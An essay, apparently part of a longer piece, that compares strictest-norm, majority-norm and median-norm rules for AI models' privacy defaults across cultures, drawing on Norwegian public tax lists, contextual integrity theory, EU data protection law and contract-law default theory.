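# Strictest-Norm and Majority-Norm Rules for AI Privacy Defaults

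## What a privacy default is, and how three rules would set it

A privacy default is what an AI model does with personal information when neither instructions nor context settles whether to share it. Companies offer the same model in many countries, and people in those countries disagree about what anyone may pass on about a neighbour, a colleague or a relative, so a developer needs a rule for handling the disagreement. Under the strictest-norm rule, the model follows the most protective norm that any relevant community holds. The main alternatives are to follow the majority norm or the median norm.

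A user might ask an assistant with web access for a named neighbour's taxable income. In Norway this is a routine question with an official answer. According to *Search the tax lists*, a guide from the Norwegian tax administration (Skatteetaten), anyone aged 16 or over can log in, search for a person and read that person's net income, net wealth, tax, year of birth, postal area and tax municipality. Each searcher can view the figures of up to 500 people a month. The neighbour can also log in and see the searcher's name, year of birth and postal area, and the time of the lookup (Hole, *Slik søker du i skattelistene*, 2026). Nobody can opt out, although the lists omit minors, the dead, people with secret addresses and anyone whose entry could reveal a client relationship. Parliament's stated reason for making the lists public is that society must be able to check how the state assesses tax.

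The practice goes back to at least 1863, according to a ministry consultation paper on the Norwegian government's website, regjeringen.no. People made about 1.3 million searches in the year before the 2025 lists came out, according to Vest-Telemark Blad's *Skatteetaten har publisert skattelistene for 2025* (2026). Elsewhere the same question is intrusive. In the United States, ordinary taxpayers' details are private, though many states post the names of people who have not paid, according to *Norwegian personal tax data revealed*, a 2009 post on the American tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

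### Contextual integrity and its five parameters

Most research on what AI assistants may share starts from contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. Its central claim, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum state it in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), is that privacy is appropriate information flow. The theory divides social life into contexts such as healthcare, education and commerce, each with its own purposes and with privacy norms that prescribe some flows of information and rule out others. A complete description of a norm specifies five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. The most familiar transmission principle is "with consent"; others include "with notice" and "reciprocally".

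Filling in the parameters for the neighbour's income shows why the Norwegian practice does not simply carry over to an assistant.

| Parameter | Official Norwegian search | Assistant that finds the figure on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The neighbour | The neighbour |
| Sender | The tax administration | The assistant |
| Recipient | A logged-in person aged 16 or over | Whoever is typing |
| Information type | Net income for one year | The same figure |
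| Transmission principle | The neighbour learns who looked; 500 views a month | None |

Three of the five rows differ. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, stress that a change in any one parameter makes a new flow, which may breach a norm that the old flow respected. The last row seems to matter most to Norwegians themselves. Searches fell from 17 million in 2013 to just over 2 million once people could see who had looked them up, as newsinenglish.no, a news site about Norway, reported. The figures had not changed. What had gone was the searcher's anonymity, and most of the searching went with it. (The drop shows how searchers felt about exposure, and only indirectly what the people in the lists wanted.)

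An assistant that answered from an ordinary web search would restore the anonymity. The press receives complete lists under an agreement that limits their use to journalism. In an old letter to newsrooms, NR, the Norwegian editors' association, already distinguished journalists' access from the public's, which required a login. So a figure on the open web probably came from a news story or from a copy circulating outside these conditions.

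There may also be no norm to consult. Engelmann and Nissenbaum grant that norms do not cover every possible flow of information, and that where no norm applies, it can be indeterminate whether a flow is appropriate. An AI assistant is a new kind of sender, so few communities can have a long-standing view on what it may repeat about their neighbors.

### Norms, preferences and defaults

A privacy norm is a standard shared by a community, while a privacy preference is what one individual wants, whatever the standard. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of assistants that fill in web forms, takes contextual integrity to concern only widely accepted societal norms, not individual preferences.

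Norms and personal preferences differ even in Norway, where the norm is openness. In a 2011 committee report of the Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, some members called unrestricted publication of tax lists a real problem and wanted the government to ban it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found something similar for everyday etiquette. It asked people in five countries whether someone in a given situation should follow the local custom or a personal preference, and participants agreed with one another least when they judged their own culture. A sentence such as "Norwegians accept public tax lists" therefore describes a standard that some Norwegians reject.

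Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that "norm" can mean either what people commonly do and expect or what they ought to do. Their theory adds a test of legitimacy, under which a norm is defensible if it supports the purposes of its context. Parliament's argument about checking the tax authorities is an attempt to pass that test. The three rules below do not apply this test, because they count or compare norms as they stand.

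A default is weaker than a prohibition because context can override it. If the neighbour asks for his own income figure, or a Norwegian newspaper sets up the assistant for reporters who work under the press agreement, the default no longer applies. A fixed prohibition on income data would block both requests. Information about a person's preferences can also override the default. If the user mentions that the neighbour has asked people not to discuss his finances, the model has better evidence than a guess about his community. The rules apply only when the model has little more than a name and a question.

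### Three rules, applied to three communities

Suppose the model serves three communities of 60, 25 and 15 million people, and, for simplicity, that everyone in a community shares its norm. The largest has a norm like Norway's, under which anyone may learn a neighbour's income provided the neighbour is told who asked. The second lets anyone look without conditions, and its members don't mind if the neighbour is told. In the smallest, income is between the taxpayer and the tax office, and nobody may pass it on.

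Under **the strictest-norm rule**, the assistant withholds information whenever any relevant community's norm forbids the flow. The community of 15 million forbids this flow with or without notice, so the assistant withholds the figure. It would do the same if the community had only 15 thousand people.

**The majority-norm rule** is to allow or withhold according to what more than half of those counted accept, though who should count is itself disputed. The rule needs a yes-or-no question, and the result depends on the wording. If the question is whether the assistant may give the figure without telling the neighbour, only 25 million people accept, so it withholds. If the question is whether it may give the figure when the neighbour learns of the request, 85 million accept, so it answers. A developer who asked only whether people may learn their neighbours' incomes at all would also count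 85 million in favour, and might then build an assistant that gives the figure without telling the neighbour, which 75 million people reject.

**The median-norm rule** applies where strictness comes in degrees, and it adopts the degree at the middle of the distribution. Of the 100 million people, 25 million ask for no condition, 60 million ask for notice, and 15 million forbid the flow. In order of strictness, the midpoint falls among those who ask for notice. The assistant would therefore point the user to an official search that notifies the neighbour, and would decline to repeat a figure from anywhere else.

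A little notation shows how closely the rules are related. Let *d* stand for a degree of strictness, from "no condition" through "with notice" to "never", and let *F(d)* be the share of people whose norm is satisfied at that degree. Anyone satisfied at one degree is also satisfied at every stricter one, so *F* can only rise as *d* gets stricter. In the example:

- *F*(no condition) = 0.25
- *F*(with notice) = 0.85
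- *F*(never) = 1

Leaving exact ties aside, the median is the most permissive degree at which *F* exceeds one half, and so the most permissive degree that a majority accepts. The majority and median rules therefore agree when people are asked about each degree separately, and differ when the question is coarser than their norms. The strictest-norm rule raises the threshold from one half to 1, so it selects the most permissive degree that everyone accepts. All of this assumes that the norms fit on a single scale, which is open to doubt.

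Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use a test for a single flow that is close to the strictest-norm rule. Following earlier work on contextual integrity, they deem a flow appropriate if no norm explicitly forbids it and at least one norm allows it. Applied across communities, the first condition is the strictest-norm rule. The second condition also blocks flows that no community has a norm about, and there could be many of those for a sender as new as an AI assistant.

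### Whose community is relevant?

None of these definitions specifies which communities count, and that choice can reverse the result. Suppose the user belongs to the 25 million who set no conditions, while the neighbour grew up among the 15 million and keeps their norm. The user wants the assistant to forward the figure to a cousin, who lives among the 60 million.

If the relevant community is the user's, the assistant sends the figure. If it is the neighbour's, as the data subject, the assistant withholds it. If it is the cousin's, as the recipient, the assistant may send the figure once the neighbour knows. In each case only one community is relevant, so all three rules give the same answer. They can differ only when several communities are relevant. If every community the model serves is relevant, the strictest-norm rule withholds the figure even when the user, the neighbour and the cousin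 all live among the 60 million and the neighbour receives notice. Some of the disagreement between strict and majority rules may be about which communities are relevant. A community also need not be a country, and the 15 million could be a religious minority spread across the other two.

Researchers tend to settle the point by stipulation. Borah and colleagues take the local norm from the country of the person on the receiving end of an act, such as the host at a dinner. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues adjusted their invented users so that all lived in the United States, partly to limit the range of norms that could apply. Both choices are sensible in an experiment, but the developer of a model with users everywhere can't settle the point this way.

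### Why a single model cannot avoid choosing

A developer can't stay out of the dispute by writing no rule, because the model will still respond in some way when a user asks about the neighbour. Declining treats the neighbour as the 15 million prescribe, while answering from a web page treats him in a way the 25 million allow. The assistant could ask which country's rules apply, and often that would be reasonable, but the user can't speak for the neighbour, who is not in the conversation.

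Without a written rule, a model's privacy default comes from its training. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu gave several language models thousands of short scenarios about smart home devices, each with all five parameters filled in, and asked how acceptable each flow was. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, consistently rated sharing for advertising and indefinite storage as unacceptable, and mostly objected to sharing audio or video of the owner. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu call this kind of learned skew a privacy bias. The bias differed between models, and rewording the question or reordering the answer scale could change the ratings, so an unwritten default is also unstable. Borah and colleagues saw a related drift in etiquette. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, pushed Meta's Llama towards personal preference and Mistral's model towards the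 local norm.

Developers make the choice even earlier, when they decide how to handle disagreement among human labellers. Engelmann and Nissenbaum note that the usual method is majority voting, which keeps one label as correct and discards the rest. This is a majority rule on a small scale. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues instead counted a piece of information as necessary for a form only if none of their eight raters disagreed, which is close to the strictest-norm rule.

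Developers also cannot yet rely on the model to work out the local norm. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four frontier models with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much the societies differ, and prompts in local languages helped only modestly. Models may also make more errors for some countries than for others. *Cultural Compass* (2026) tested three somewhat older models and found fewer violations of the norms of Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than of Chinese or South Korean norms. Both studies cover everyday conduct in general, so they apply to privacy by analogy, but they give little reason to expect that a model without a set default would treat the three communities alike.

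People who would set the default differently disagree on four questions. The first is whether norms can be ranked from strict to permissive at all, since without a ranking there may be no "strictest norm". The second is whether revealing something that should have stayed private is worse than failing to help, as supporters of strictness generally assume. The third is how much people lose when strict defaults lead to refused and incomplete answers. Finally, people with permissive norms, such as a Norwegian who regards the tax lists as a check on the state, may ask whether a strict default protects them or just overrides their norms.

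## The case for following the strictest norm

No one appears to have published a defence of the pure strictest-norm rule for AI models. The ideas behind it are familiar, though, from European data protection law and from companies that apply parts of that law worldwide. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Nobody can recall information once someone has disclosed it.
2. The data subject is often absent from the conversation and has not consented.
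3. The model usually cannot tell which community the data subject belongs to.
4. A user with permissive norms can relax a strict default, while an exposed person cannot undo the exposure.
5. So the model should withhold information whenever any relevant community's norm forbids the flow.

The example of the neighbour's income seems to fit this argument well. A user who doesn't get the figure usually loses little, while disclosure costs a neighbour whose community keeps income between taxpayer and tax office privacy that can't be restored. But each of the four premises holds only under certain conditions, and even together they aren't enough to support the conclusion.

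### What each premise needs

A user who has read the neighbour's income cannot unlearn it, but the law can make the figure harder for others to find. EU law gives people a right to de-referencing, which requires a search engine to remove certain links from the results for a search on their name. The right can apply even when the linked page is lawful and stays online, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained in *Google v CNIL* (2019), a case about how far such removals must reach. The judgment also shows why this remedy is partial, since search engines make information ubiquitous and a link found outside the EU can affect a person inside it immediately. An assistant with web access has a similar reach. The premise therefore holds best for information that few people have seen. It also leaves out equally permanent harms of silence, such as those to someone who never learns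 that a new partner has a history of violence.

When somebody else asks about an absent data subject, the person with the most to lose cannot correct the model's guess. An assistant filling in a form for its own user, by contrast, can ask whether to include a detail. Absence does not amount to objection, though, since people talk about absent friends constantly and contextual integrity treats consent as one transmission principle among several. An assistant that needed consent from everyone mentioned could not help a user choose a birthday present for her brother. European law gives the data subject's interests considerable weight. The CJEU has held that, as a rule, the data subject's rights override the public's interest in finding the information by searching the person's name, although a role in public life can reverse the result.

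Some evidence suggests that models guess badly about communities' norms. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared language models' default responses with records of cultural norms. The defaults matched 64–74% of the norms recorded for English-speaking countries, but 38–50% of the others. The comparison covered cultural norms in general, so the figures for privacy could differ. How much a model knows about the community also varies. A user may mention where the neighbour grew up, or a company may deploy the assistant in a single office in Oslo. Once the model knows the community, the premise supports following that community's norm and gives no reason to choose a stricter one.

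The comparison in the fourth premise involves two different people. The user relaxes the default, and the neighbour bears the result. If a sentence from the user is enough, the neighbour's protection lasts until somebody makes something up. *The Culture Within* suggests that this would often work. When a prompt stated a norm, most models adopted it in most cases whether or not it was correct, with only 8 to 11 percentage points between true norms and false ones. Qwen, a Chinese model family, was more discriminating, but still adopted 48.9% of the false norms against 85.3% of the true ones. Honest users can have the opposite problem. If they described their own custom correctly without naming the country, and the custom differed from the model's default, the models disbelieved them in about a third of cases. So the premise needs a way of relaxing the default that rests on more than the user's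 word, such as the neighbour's own agreement or an official search that notifies him. (Whether users would bother to relax a default at all is disputed.)

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises support caution in proportion to the chance that the neighbour would object, whereas the strictest-norm rule withholds at any chance above zero. Suppose the only available information is that the neighbour is one of the 100 million people in the example and would receive notice, so that only the 15 million object. Sharing then wrongs him with probability 0.15, and withholding needlessly fails the user with probability 0.85. To minimise expected harm, the model should withhold only if a wrongful disclosure is more than about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as bad as a needless refusal. If the strict community has 15 thousand members, the required ratio rises to about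 6,700. The rule withholds in both cases, so its defender must either show that a wrongful disclosure is enormously worse than a needless refusal or give a reason that does not depend on adding up harms.

### Protecting people whom the majority exposes

One reason to follow the strictest norm is that a majority norm can harm people with less power. In a town where nearly everyone shares a religion, people may treat a neighbour's churchgoing as small talk. But someone who has quietly left that religion can lose a job or family if others discuss their attendance. A survey of the town would find a large majority in favour of the permissive norm, but most respondents would have nothing at stake. The same problem could arise with a person's immigration status or a past stay in a psychiatric ward.

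A majority rule would repeatedly expose the same people, because a small group with unusual risks would keep being outvoted. The strictest-norm rule gives that group a veto. On this view, the neighbour has a claim against exposure that the convenience of many users does not cancel, however small his community is. The argument avoids having to calculate expected harm, but only by treating privacy norms as something close to rights.

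No study seems to have tested whether majority-based defaults in AI models expose minorities more than strict ones do. *The Culture Within* comes closest. It reports a gap between English-speaking countries and the rest, which is a reason to expect a model's errors to fall unevenly. However, country is a poor stand-in for power, and the convert in the example belongs to the same country as his neighbours.

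Strict norms can also protect the powerful. A norm that family matters stay in the family benefits a violent husband, and a norm against mentioning pay makes it easier for an employer to underpay some of the staff. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a study of how to generate cultural norms as guidance for language models, warns that a culturally recognised practice can perpetuate discrimination. The argument from power therefore supports withholding facts that make the data subject vulnerable, but it gives little support to withholding whatever any community calls private.

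### Leaving a margin for error

A developer might also choose a strict default because models share more than their developers intend. In the example of the three communities, suppose training errors make the model one step more permissive than intended. A developer who aims for "with notice" then gets "no condition", which satisfies 25 million people, while one who aims for "never" gets "with notice", which satisfies 85 million and is the median rule's target.

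Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, report much larger errors in this direction. They fine-tuned six models, training the finished models further on a small specialised dataset. The main dataset held 3,000 invented requests to an office assistant, each with two replies that did the job equally well. In the control replies, the assistant treated emails, files and logs as off limits until the user confirmed. In the helpful replies, it used whatever it judged relevant without asking. Each model learned from one set of replies or the other.

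Goel and colleagues then tested the models on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios outside the office training data. In one, a bank manager wants to help his son with a school project on savings, and his notes contain a customer's balance. The model has to answer whether including such a detail in a message is acceptable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After helpful replies | After control replies |
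|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5 | 50.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 11.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 |

Guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%. At 1.6%, GPT-4o-mini had not become confused. It had come to approve nearly every disclosure.

Existing datasets had smaller effects. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 24%, relative to its starting point, after training on conversations about emotional situations, and by 17% after training on customer-support chats. Training on code that prints its internal variables, which contains no social information, lowered the score by 20%, while training on school mathematics lowered it by less than 2%. After the emotional and customer-support training, scores on tests of safety and common sense changed by little more than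 5% in either direction, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the loss of privacy.

These results have several limitations. The test records what a model calls acceptable, which may differ from what it would include in a message. The correct answer is always to withhold, so a model that refused to share anything would get a perfect score. "Benign" is also a generous description of the main dataset, because the prompt used to generate the helpful replies specified that they should cross boundaries. Goel and colleagues describe the decline after control training as negligible, but three of the six models lost about 14–17% of their original score, so fine-tuning itself may cause some of the loss. On a second test, about personal details that an assistant remembers from earlier sessions, training on the helpful replies did less harm and one model improved. All six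 models date from 2023 to 2025.

If newer models behave similarly, a strict default would make up for only the smaller errors. A model that approves nearly every disclosure has stopped applying its default, so a stricter one will not help much. Changes to the training data did help. When Goel and colleagues removed the 10% of emotional conversations that most degraded privacy, GPT-4o-mini's loss fell from 24% to 15%. Replacing half of the helpful office replies with cautious ones reduced its loss from 98% to 65%, which is still severe.

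Models can err towards strictness too. Borah and colleagues found that models often over-enforced a named cultural norm in everyday privacy matters where human participants would have let personal preference decide. If a developer's model already does this, aiming for an even stricter norm would make the over-enforcement worse. The size of the margin should depend on measured errors, and there is no reason for it to match the strictest norm in the world. A supporter of the majority rule could add the same margin to the majority's norm.

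### Strict defaults in European law and global business

The clearest legal model for a protective default is Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data they collect, how extensively they use it, how long they keep it and who can access it. In particular, data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". For instance, a new social network profile should start out closed to the public.

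*Recommendations on shaping technology according to GDPR provisions* (2019) interprets the article as requiring protective settings that apply until the user changes them. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, put it more simply to Canadian parliamentarians. According to openparliament.ca, he said that where a system has several settings, "the starting one should be the one closer to the data subject's rights". Like the strictest-norm rule, this approach does not depend on how many people would prefer another setting.

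The first difference is that Article 25(2) ties strictness to a purpose, so it does not prevent an organisation from using an income figure that a legitimate purpose requires. The second, more important difference is that the data subject is the one who intervenes. Under Article 25(2) the neighbour can open up his own data, while in the fourth premise the user does it for him. The European model fits an assistant well when the assistant handles the user's own information. For other people's information, the model supports a strict default that the absent person can relax.

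Some companies have voluntarily extended European privacy protections beyond Europe. In May 2018, days before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft announced that it would give its consumer customers worldwide the law's core rights, which are to know what data the company holds about them, to correct or delete that data, and to move it elsewhere. Its stated reasons were that privacy is a fundamental human right, that people use only technology they trust, and that the GDPR contains principles relevant everywhere. MediaPost's *Microsoft Extends GDPR Observance Worldwide* contrasted the announcement with a recent statement by Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg that left room for variations.

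Microsoft's decision shows that a company can choose to apply a strict standard globally. It is weaker support for withholding information, because a customer in a permissive country loses nothing by having a right to delete data and can ignore it, while refusing to state the neighbour's income denies the user information they asked for.

Law professor Anu Bradford gives a more practical explanation of why companies adopt the strictest standard. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that the EU can set standards for much of the world without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. According to an account in the Revue Européenne du Droit, the conditions include a regulator with a big market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The regulator's targets must also be unable to escape, as with consumers, who do not move away when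 regulation tightens. Bradford adds that companies must find it easier to run one version of a product than several. A company that has to satisfy the EU anyway may then give everyone the European version.

This mechanism favours the strictest *large* regulator because it depends on market power, which a community of 15 thousand people lacks. It also explains what companies do, but not whether they are right to do it. For AI models, the condition about running one version only partly holds. A developer can easily give the same model different instructions in different countries, but the user's country reveals little about the neighbour's.

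### Google v CNIL and the limits of exporting strictness

*Google v CNIL* shows that European privacy law does not follow the strictest norm without limit. In May 2015 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, ordered Google to remove links from every version of its search engine whenever it granted a de-referencing request. Google removed them only from the versions for EU member states. It later offered to block the results for users whose internet address was in the data subject's country, whichever version they used, but the CNIL found this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016. Google challenged the fine before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the CJEU how widely EU law required links to be removed.

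The CJEU accepted much of the case for strictness. It said that worldwide removal would meet the aim of a high level of data protection "in full". It also said that the harm searches abroad can do to a person in the EU would justify EU legislation requiring such removal. But it found that existing law did not require this. It noted that many countries do not recognise a right to de-referencing or take a different approach to it, and that the balance between privacy and freedom of information is likely to vary significantly around the world. Google had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all member states, and to prevent or at least seriously discourage users in those states from getting round the removal. The court added that the public's interest in access may differ even between member states.

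Under the judgment, EU law does not forbid worldwide removal, and a national authority may still order it after weighing the data subject's privacy against freedom of information under national standards. European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) argued that this passage seems to neutralise Google's apparent victory. Legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute's *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2020) notes that observers had seen the ruling as a win for Google and for interveners such as Microsoft. So Microsoft, which had extended data rights to its customers worldwide, apparently did not want compulsory removals to apply worldwide too.

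In March 2020 the Conseil d'État annulled the CNIL's decision. According to IRIS Legal Observations, a publication on media law, the reason was that the CNIL had never weighed the two rights against each other. That reasoning is directly relevant to the strictest-norm rule, under which an AI withholds information as soon as it finds a norm against sharing it, without weighing that norm against anything else. But the courts were deciding what an authority may compel. An AI developer that chooses a strict default worldwide breaks no rule in *Google v CNIL*, just as Google could have voluntarily removed the links everywhere.

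### Narrower versions of the rule

The most obvious objection is that the rule lets a small community govern everyone. If 15,000 people forbid a flow, 100 million lose it, including all those who regard the information as public. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects to the Brussels effect on similar grounds. Its *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) criticises the spread of EU rules, with little regard for local conditions, to people who had no democratic say in them. The EU at least has a legislature to make its rules, whereas a small community whose norm a developer found in a survey would be governing others without having asked to.

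A defender can answer by counting only communities that include someone the flow affects. If the user, the neighbour and the cousin all belong to the 60 million, the assistant may then give the figure once the neighbour has received notice, whatever the other 40 million think. This removes the rule's oddest result, but the model still may not know which community the neighbour belongs to. If it counts every community to which the neighbour *might* belong, it will withhold information nearly as often as under the pure rule. The narrower rule therefore needs a minimum probability of membership. If the minimum is 5%, for example, a community of 15 million still counts when the model knows nothing about the neighbour, but a community of 15 thousand counts only if something in the conversation suggests the neighbour belongs to it. Where to set the minimum depends on how much worse a wrongful disclosure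 is than a needless refusal.

Another way to narrow the rule is to count only norms that are settled and defensible. A norm is settled if the community's members broadly agree on it, which can't be assumed. Even Norway's public tax lists have had opponents in parliament, and *NORMCRAFT* cautions against presenting a community as uniform or treating a common practice as an obligation. A norm is defensible if it passes contextual integrity's test of legitimacy. A norm of silence about family violence would fail that test, but the norm of the 15 million could pass, since people may report their income more honestly when they trust the tax office to keep it private.

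Developers can't find the answer in existing data. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) criticises AI research for using statutes and crowdsourced preferences as substitutes for privacy norms, because a norm's moral weight comes from the purposes of its context. For a global model, the developer will usually have to judge those purposes, so the restriction moves power from small communities to a company. *NORMCRAFT* recommends letting users contest a norm that a system has generated, but the neighbour still couldn't contest it because they aren't part of the conversation.

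With both restrictions, the model withholds information when an affected person plausibly belongs to a community with a settled and defensible norm against that flow of information. It still withholds the income figure if it knows nothing about the neighbour and the cut-off is 5%. If the neighbour clearly belongs to the 60 million, the model sends the user to the official search, where the neighbour will learn who looked.

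## The case for following the majority or median norm

Even in its narrower form, the strictest-norm rule requires refusing to share the neighbour's income with anyone who asks about a stranger, because the stranger might be one of the 15 million. A majoritarian starts from the other 85 million, who accept the flow as long as the neighbour learns who asked. A default of "with notice" therefore satisfies most of the people it could affect. The three arguments for setting the default this way are based on fit, legitimacy and contextual integrity. They need separate treatment because they don't all support the same rule.

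### Fitting as many people as possible

A default saves people effort when it matches what they would have chosen. In the example, "with notice" is the exact norm of more people than the other two defaults combined. Economists who study contracts make the same argument about incomplete agreements. Stone's 2026 essay on contract law, *Democratic Defaults*, summarises their view that parties need not spend time negotiating a term if courts would fill the gap with one they would probably have agreed to anyway.

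The median has a further advantage when strictness comes in many degrees. Suppose five people say how many days' notice a neighbour should get before a stranger sees his income, and they answer 0, 1, 2, 7 and 30. The table shows the total distance from each possible default to the five answers.

| Default | Days of notice | Distance from each person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most permissive | 0 | 0 + 1 + 2 + 7 + 30 | 40 |
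| Median | 2 | 2 + 1 + 0 + 5 + 28 | 36 |
| Mean | 8 | 8 + 7 + 6 + 1 + 22 | 44 |
| Strictest | 30 | 30 + 29 + 28 + 23 + 0 | 110 |

The median has the lowest total, as it would for any other set of numbers. Moving the default from two days to either one or three brings it a day closer to two people and a day further from the other three. From any other starting point, a step towards the median lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

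The result assumes that a day too few is as bad as a day too many. If too little notice is sufficiently worse than too much, the best default is longer than the median, and in the opposite case it is shorter. The result also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of days by which the default misses. If harm instead grows with the square of that number, the best default is the mean, eight days.

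The developer does not need to measure the distances, however. In the example of the three communities, call the gap between "no condition" and "with notice" *a*, and the gap between "with notice" and "never" *b*. In millions of people times distance, the totals are:

- no condition: 75*a* + 15*b*
- with notice: 25*a* + 15*b*
- never: 25*a* + 85*b*

"With notice" has the lowest total for any positive *a* and *b*. A developer who can rank the norms by strictness can therefore find the median without deciding how much stricter one is than another.

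The median also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. If the person who wanted 30 days asks for 300 instead, the median stays at two, while the strictest default rises to 300. The drawback is that a sincere answer of 300 doesn't move the median either, so a person who would be ruined by disclosure counts the same as one who would be mildly annoyed.

Fit is a weaker argument when people's preferences differ widely. Stone reports a warning from the contract scholars Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott that a lawmaker who wants the best compromise must know how preferences are distributed and what it costs people to replace a rule they dislike. An AI assistant's default is easier for some people to work around than for others. A user who finds "with notice" too strict can open the official search or give the assistant more context, while a neighbour who finds it too permissive may learn about the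 default only when the notice arrives.

### The claim of a shared standard

Stone thinks the variety among contracting parties undermines the efficiency argument, but she defends majoritarian defaults on other grounds. She argues that the parties have the moral authority to decide what is just between them, so a court should avoid imposing its own view. A term that typical parties would choose lets them see what is usual without prejudging anything peculiar to their relationship. She considers it a fair and neutral baseline, even if many parties end up wanting something else.

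An AI developer could similarly say that by adopting a widely shared standard, it imposes neither its own view nor that of one community. Suppose both the user and the neighbour belong to the 60 million, but the assistant doesn't know this and withholds the figure even though the neighbour would receive notice. Under the strictest-norm rule, the developer has to explain to the user that the flow is forbidden by a community that neither the user nor the neighbour belongs to. Under the majority rule, it has to explain to one of the 15 million that most people accept the flow and that his view counted as much as anyone else's, though he may still object. The strictest-norm rule gives the user's view no weight once somebody else's norm is stricter.

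The comparison with contracts has an important limit, because both parties to a contract can reject the default, while a neighbour whose income is being discussed may not have that chance. Stone holds that only the people whose rights depend on the answer have authority over an uncertain question of justice. The other members of a population of 100 million have no obvious authority over whether an assistant shares the neighbour's income. Under her principle, the assistant would ask him. A majority standard is then a substitute for his answer when nobody can get it, and its legitimacy depends on how easily he can replace it with his own.

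Stone also urges courts to be careful about filling in a market price when one side of the market is powerful, because the price may reflect that side's interests. Privacy standards could have the same defect. People who have spent years using apps that share their location may call the practice normal because they never had a realistic way to refuse it. A survey would then show public acceptance that resulted from the companies' bargaining power.

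### What contextual integrity supports

Majoritarians can also appeal to contextual integrity, the theory behind most of this research. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, who built the form-filling assistants, took the theory to concern widely accepted norms, and Nissenbaum's own account offers further support. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) denies that there is any presumption in favour of stopping a flow of information, and she refuses to equate privacy with secrecy or with sharing as little data as possible. For example, she regards it as appropriate, and no sacrifice of privacy, for tenants to give a building's owner details of their finances. The strictest-norm rule does contain a presumption in favour of stopping flows, since one prohibition outweighs any number of permissions.

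Nissenbaum presumes in favour of an established norm when a new practice breaks it, because the norm probably represents a compromise that a society has already reached among competing interests. A majoritarian can say that a developer with no time to evaluate millions of information flows should start with the same presumption.

But the presumption applies within a society, and Nissenbaum says that norms vary across cultures. Her earlier article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), already tied privacy protection to the norms of specific contexts. Pooling several societies may produce a standard that few people hold. If the three communities had 40, 20 and 40 million members, with the 20 million asking for notice, the median would still be "with notice", although four people in five hold a different norm. So contextual integrity supports following the prevailing norm of the neighbour's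 own society when the model knows which society that is, but it gives no particular reason to follow a worldwide majority or median when the model doesn't know.

### Strict defaults that make people speak up

Contract theory also contains an argument for strictness that does not depend on how many people want it. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner set it out in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), where they distinguished majoritarian defaults, the terms most parties would choose, from what they called penalty defaults. A penalty default is deliberately unwelcome to a party that knows more than the other parties or the court, so that this party reveals what it knows to escape it.

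American sales law shows the difference. If a contract for goods leaves out the price, the Uniform Commercial Code has the court fill in a reasonable one, which is a majoritarian default. If the contract leaves out the quantity, the court will usually decline to enforce it. Hardly anyone signs a contract in order to trade nothing. Some economically minded scholars therefore see a penalty default that pushes the parties to write down the quantity, which they know and the court doesn't. (Stone disagrees about the purpose. She thinks courts decline because they have no neutral way to choose a quantity.)

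An assistant is often in the court's position. The user knows why he wants the neighbour's income and who else will see it, and he may be able to ask the neighbour. If the assistant withholds the figure by default, the user has a reason to explain himself or get the neighbour's consent. This could justify a strict default that most people would never choose, because its purpose is to make them move away from it. The argument also doesn't depend on a wrongful disclosure being enormously worse than a needless refusal, since some refusals are acceptable if they cause enough users to supply the missing information.

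A majoritarian can reply that a penalty default helps only if the information it elicits is true. An assistant usually can't check a user's explanation, and *The Culture Within* shows how readily most models accept a false statement about a norm. A penalty default therefore works better when it requires something the assistant can verify, such as a message from the neighbour's own account. The default also burdens everyone who asks, including the many users with harmless reasons. Stone notes that the value of such a default depends on the parties' preferences and on how easily they can replace it. If most users give up when the assistant refuses, the default produces very little information.

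The strictest-norm rule can also reduce privacy. A woman who suspects that her former husband is understating his income to avoid child support would have to tell the assistant about the divorce before it helped her, so she would have to disclose her own private information to protect his.

Even where a penalty default works, it need not match the strictest norm anyone holds. It only has to be unwelcome enough to make the user respond, and sometimes a single question is enough, such as whether the neighbour knows about the request. The median norm in the example already has some of this effect, because it sends the user to an official search that reveals his name to the neighbour, which gives him a reason to talk to the neighbour first.

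### How training data chooses a rule

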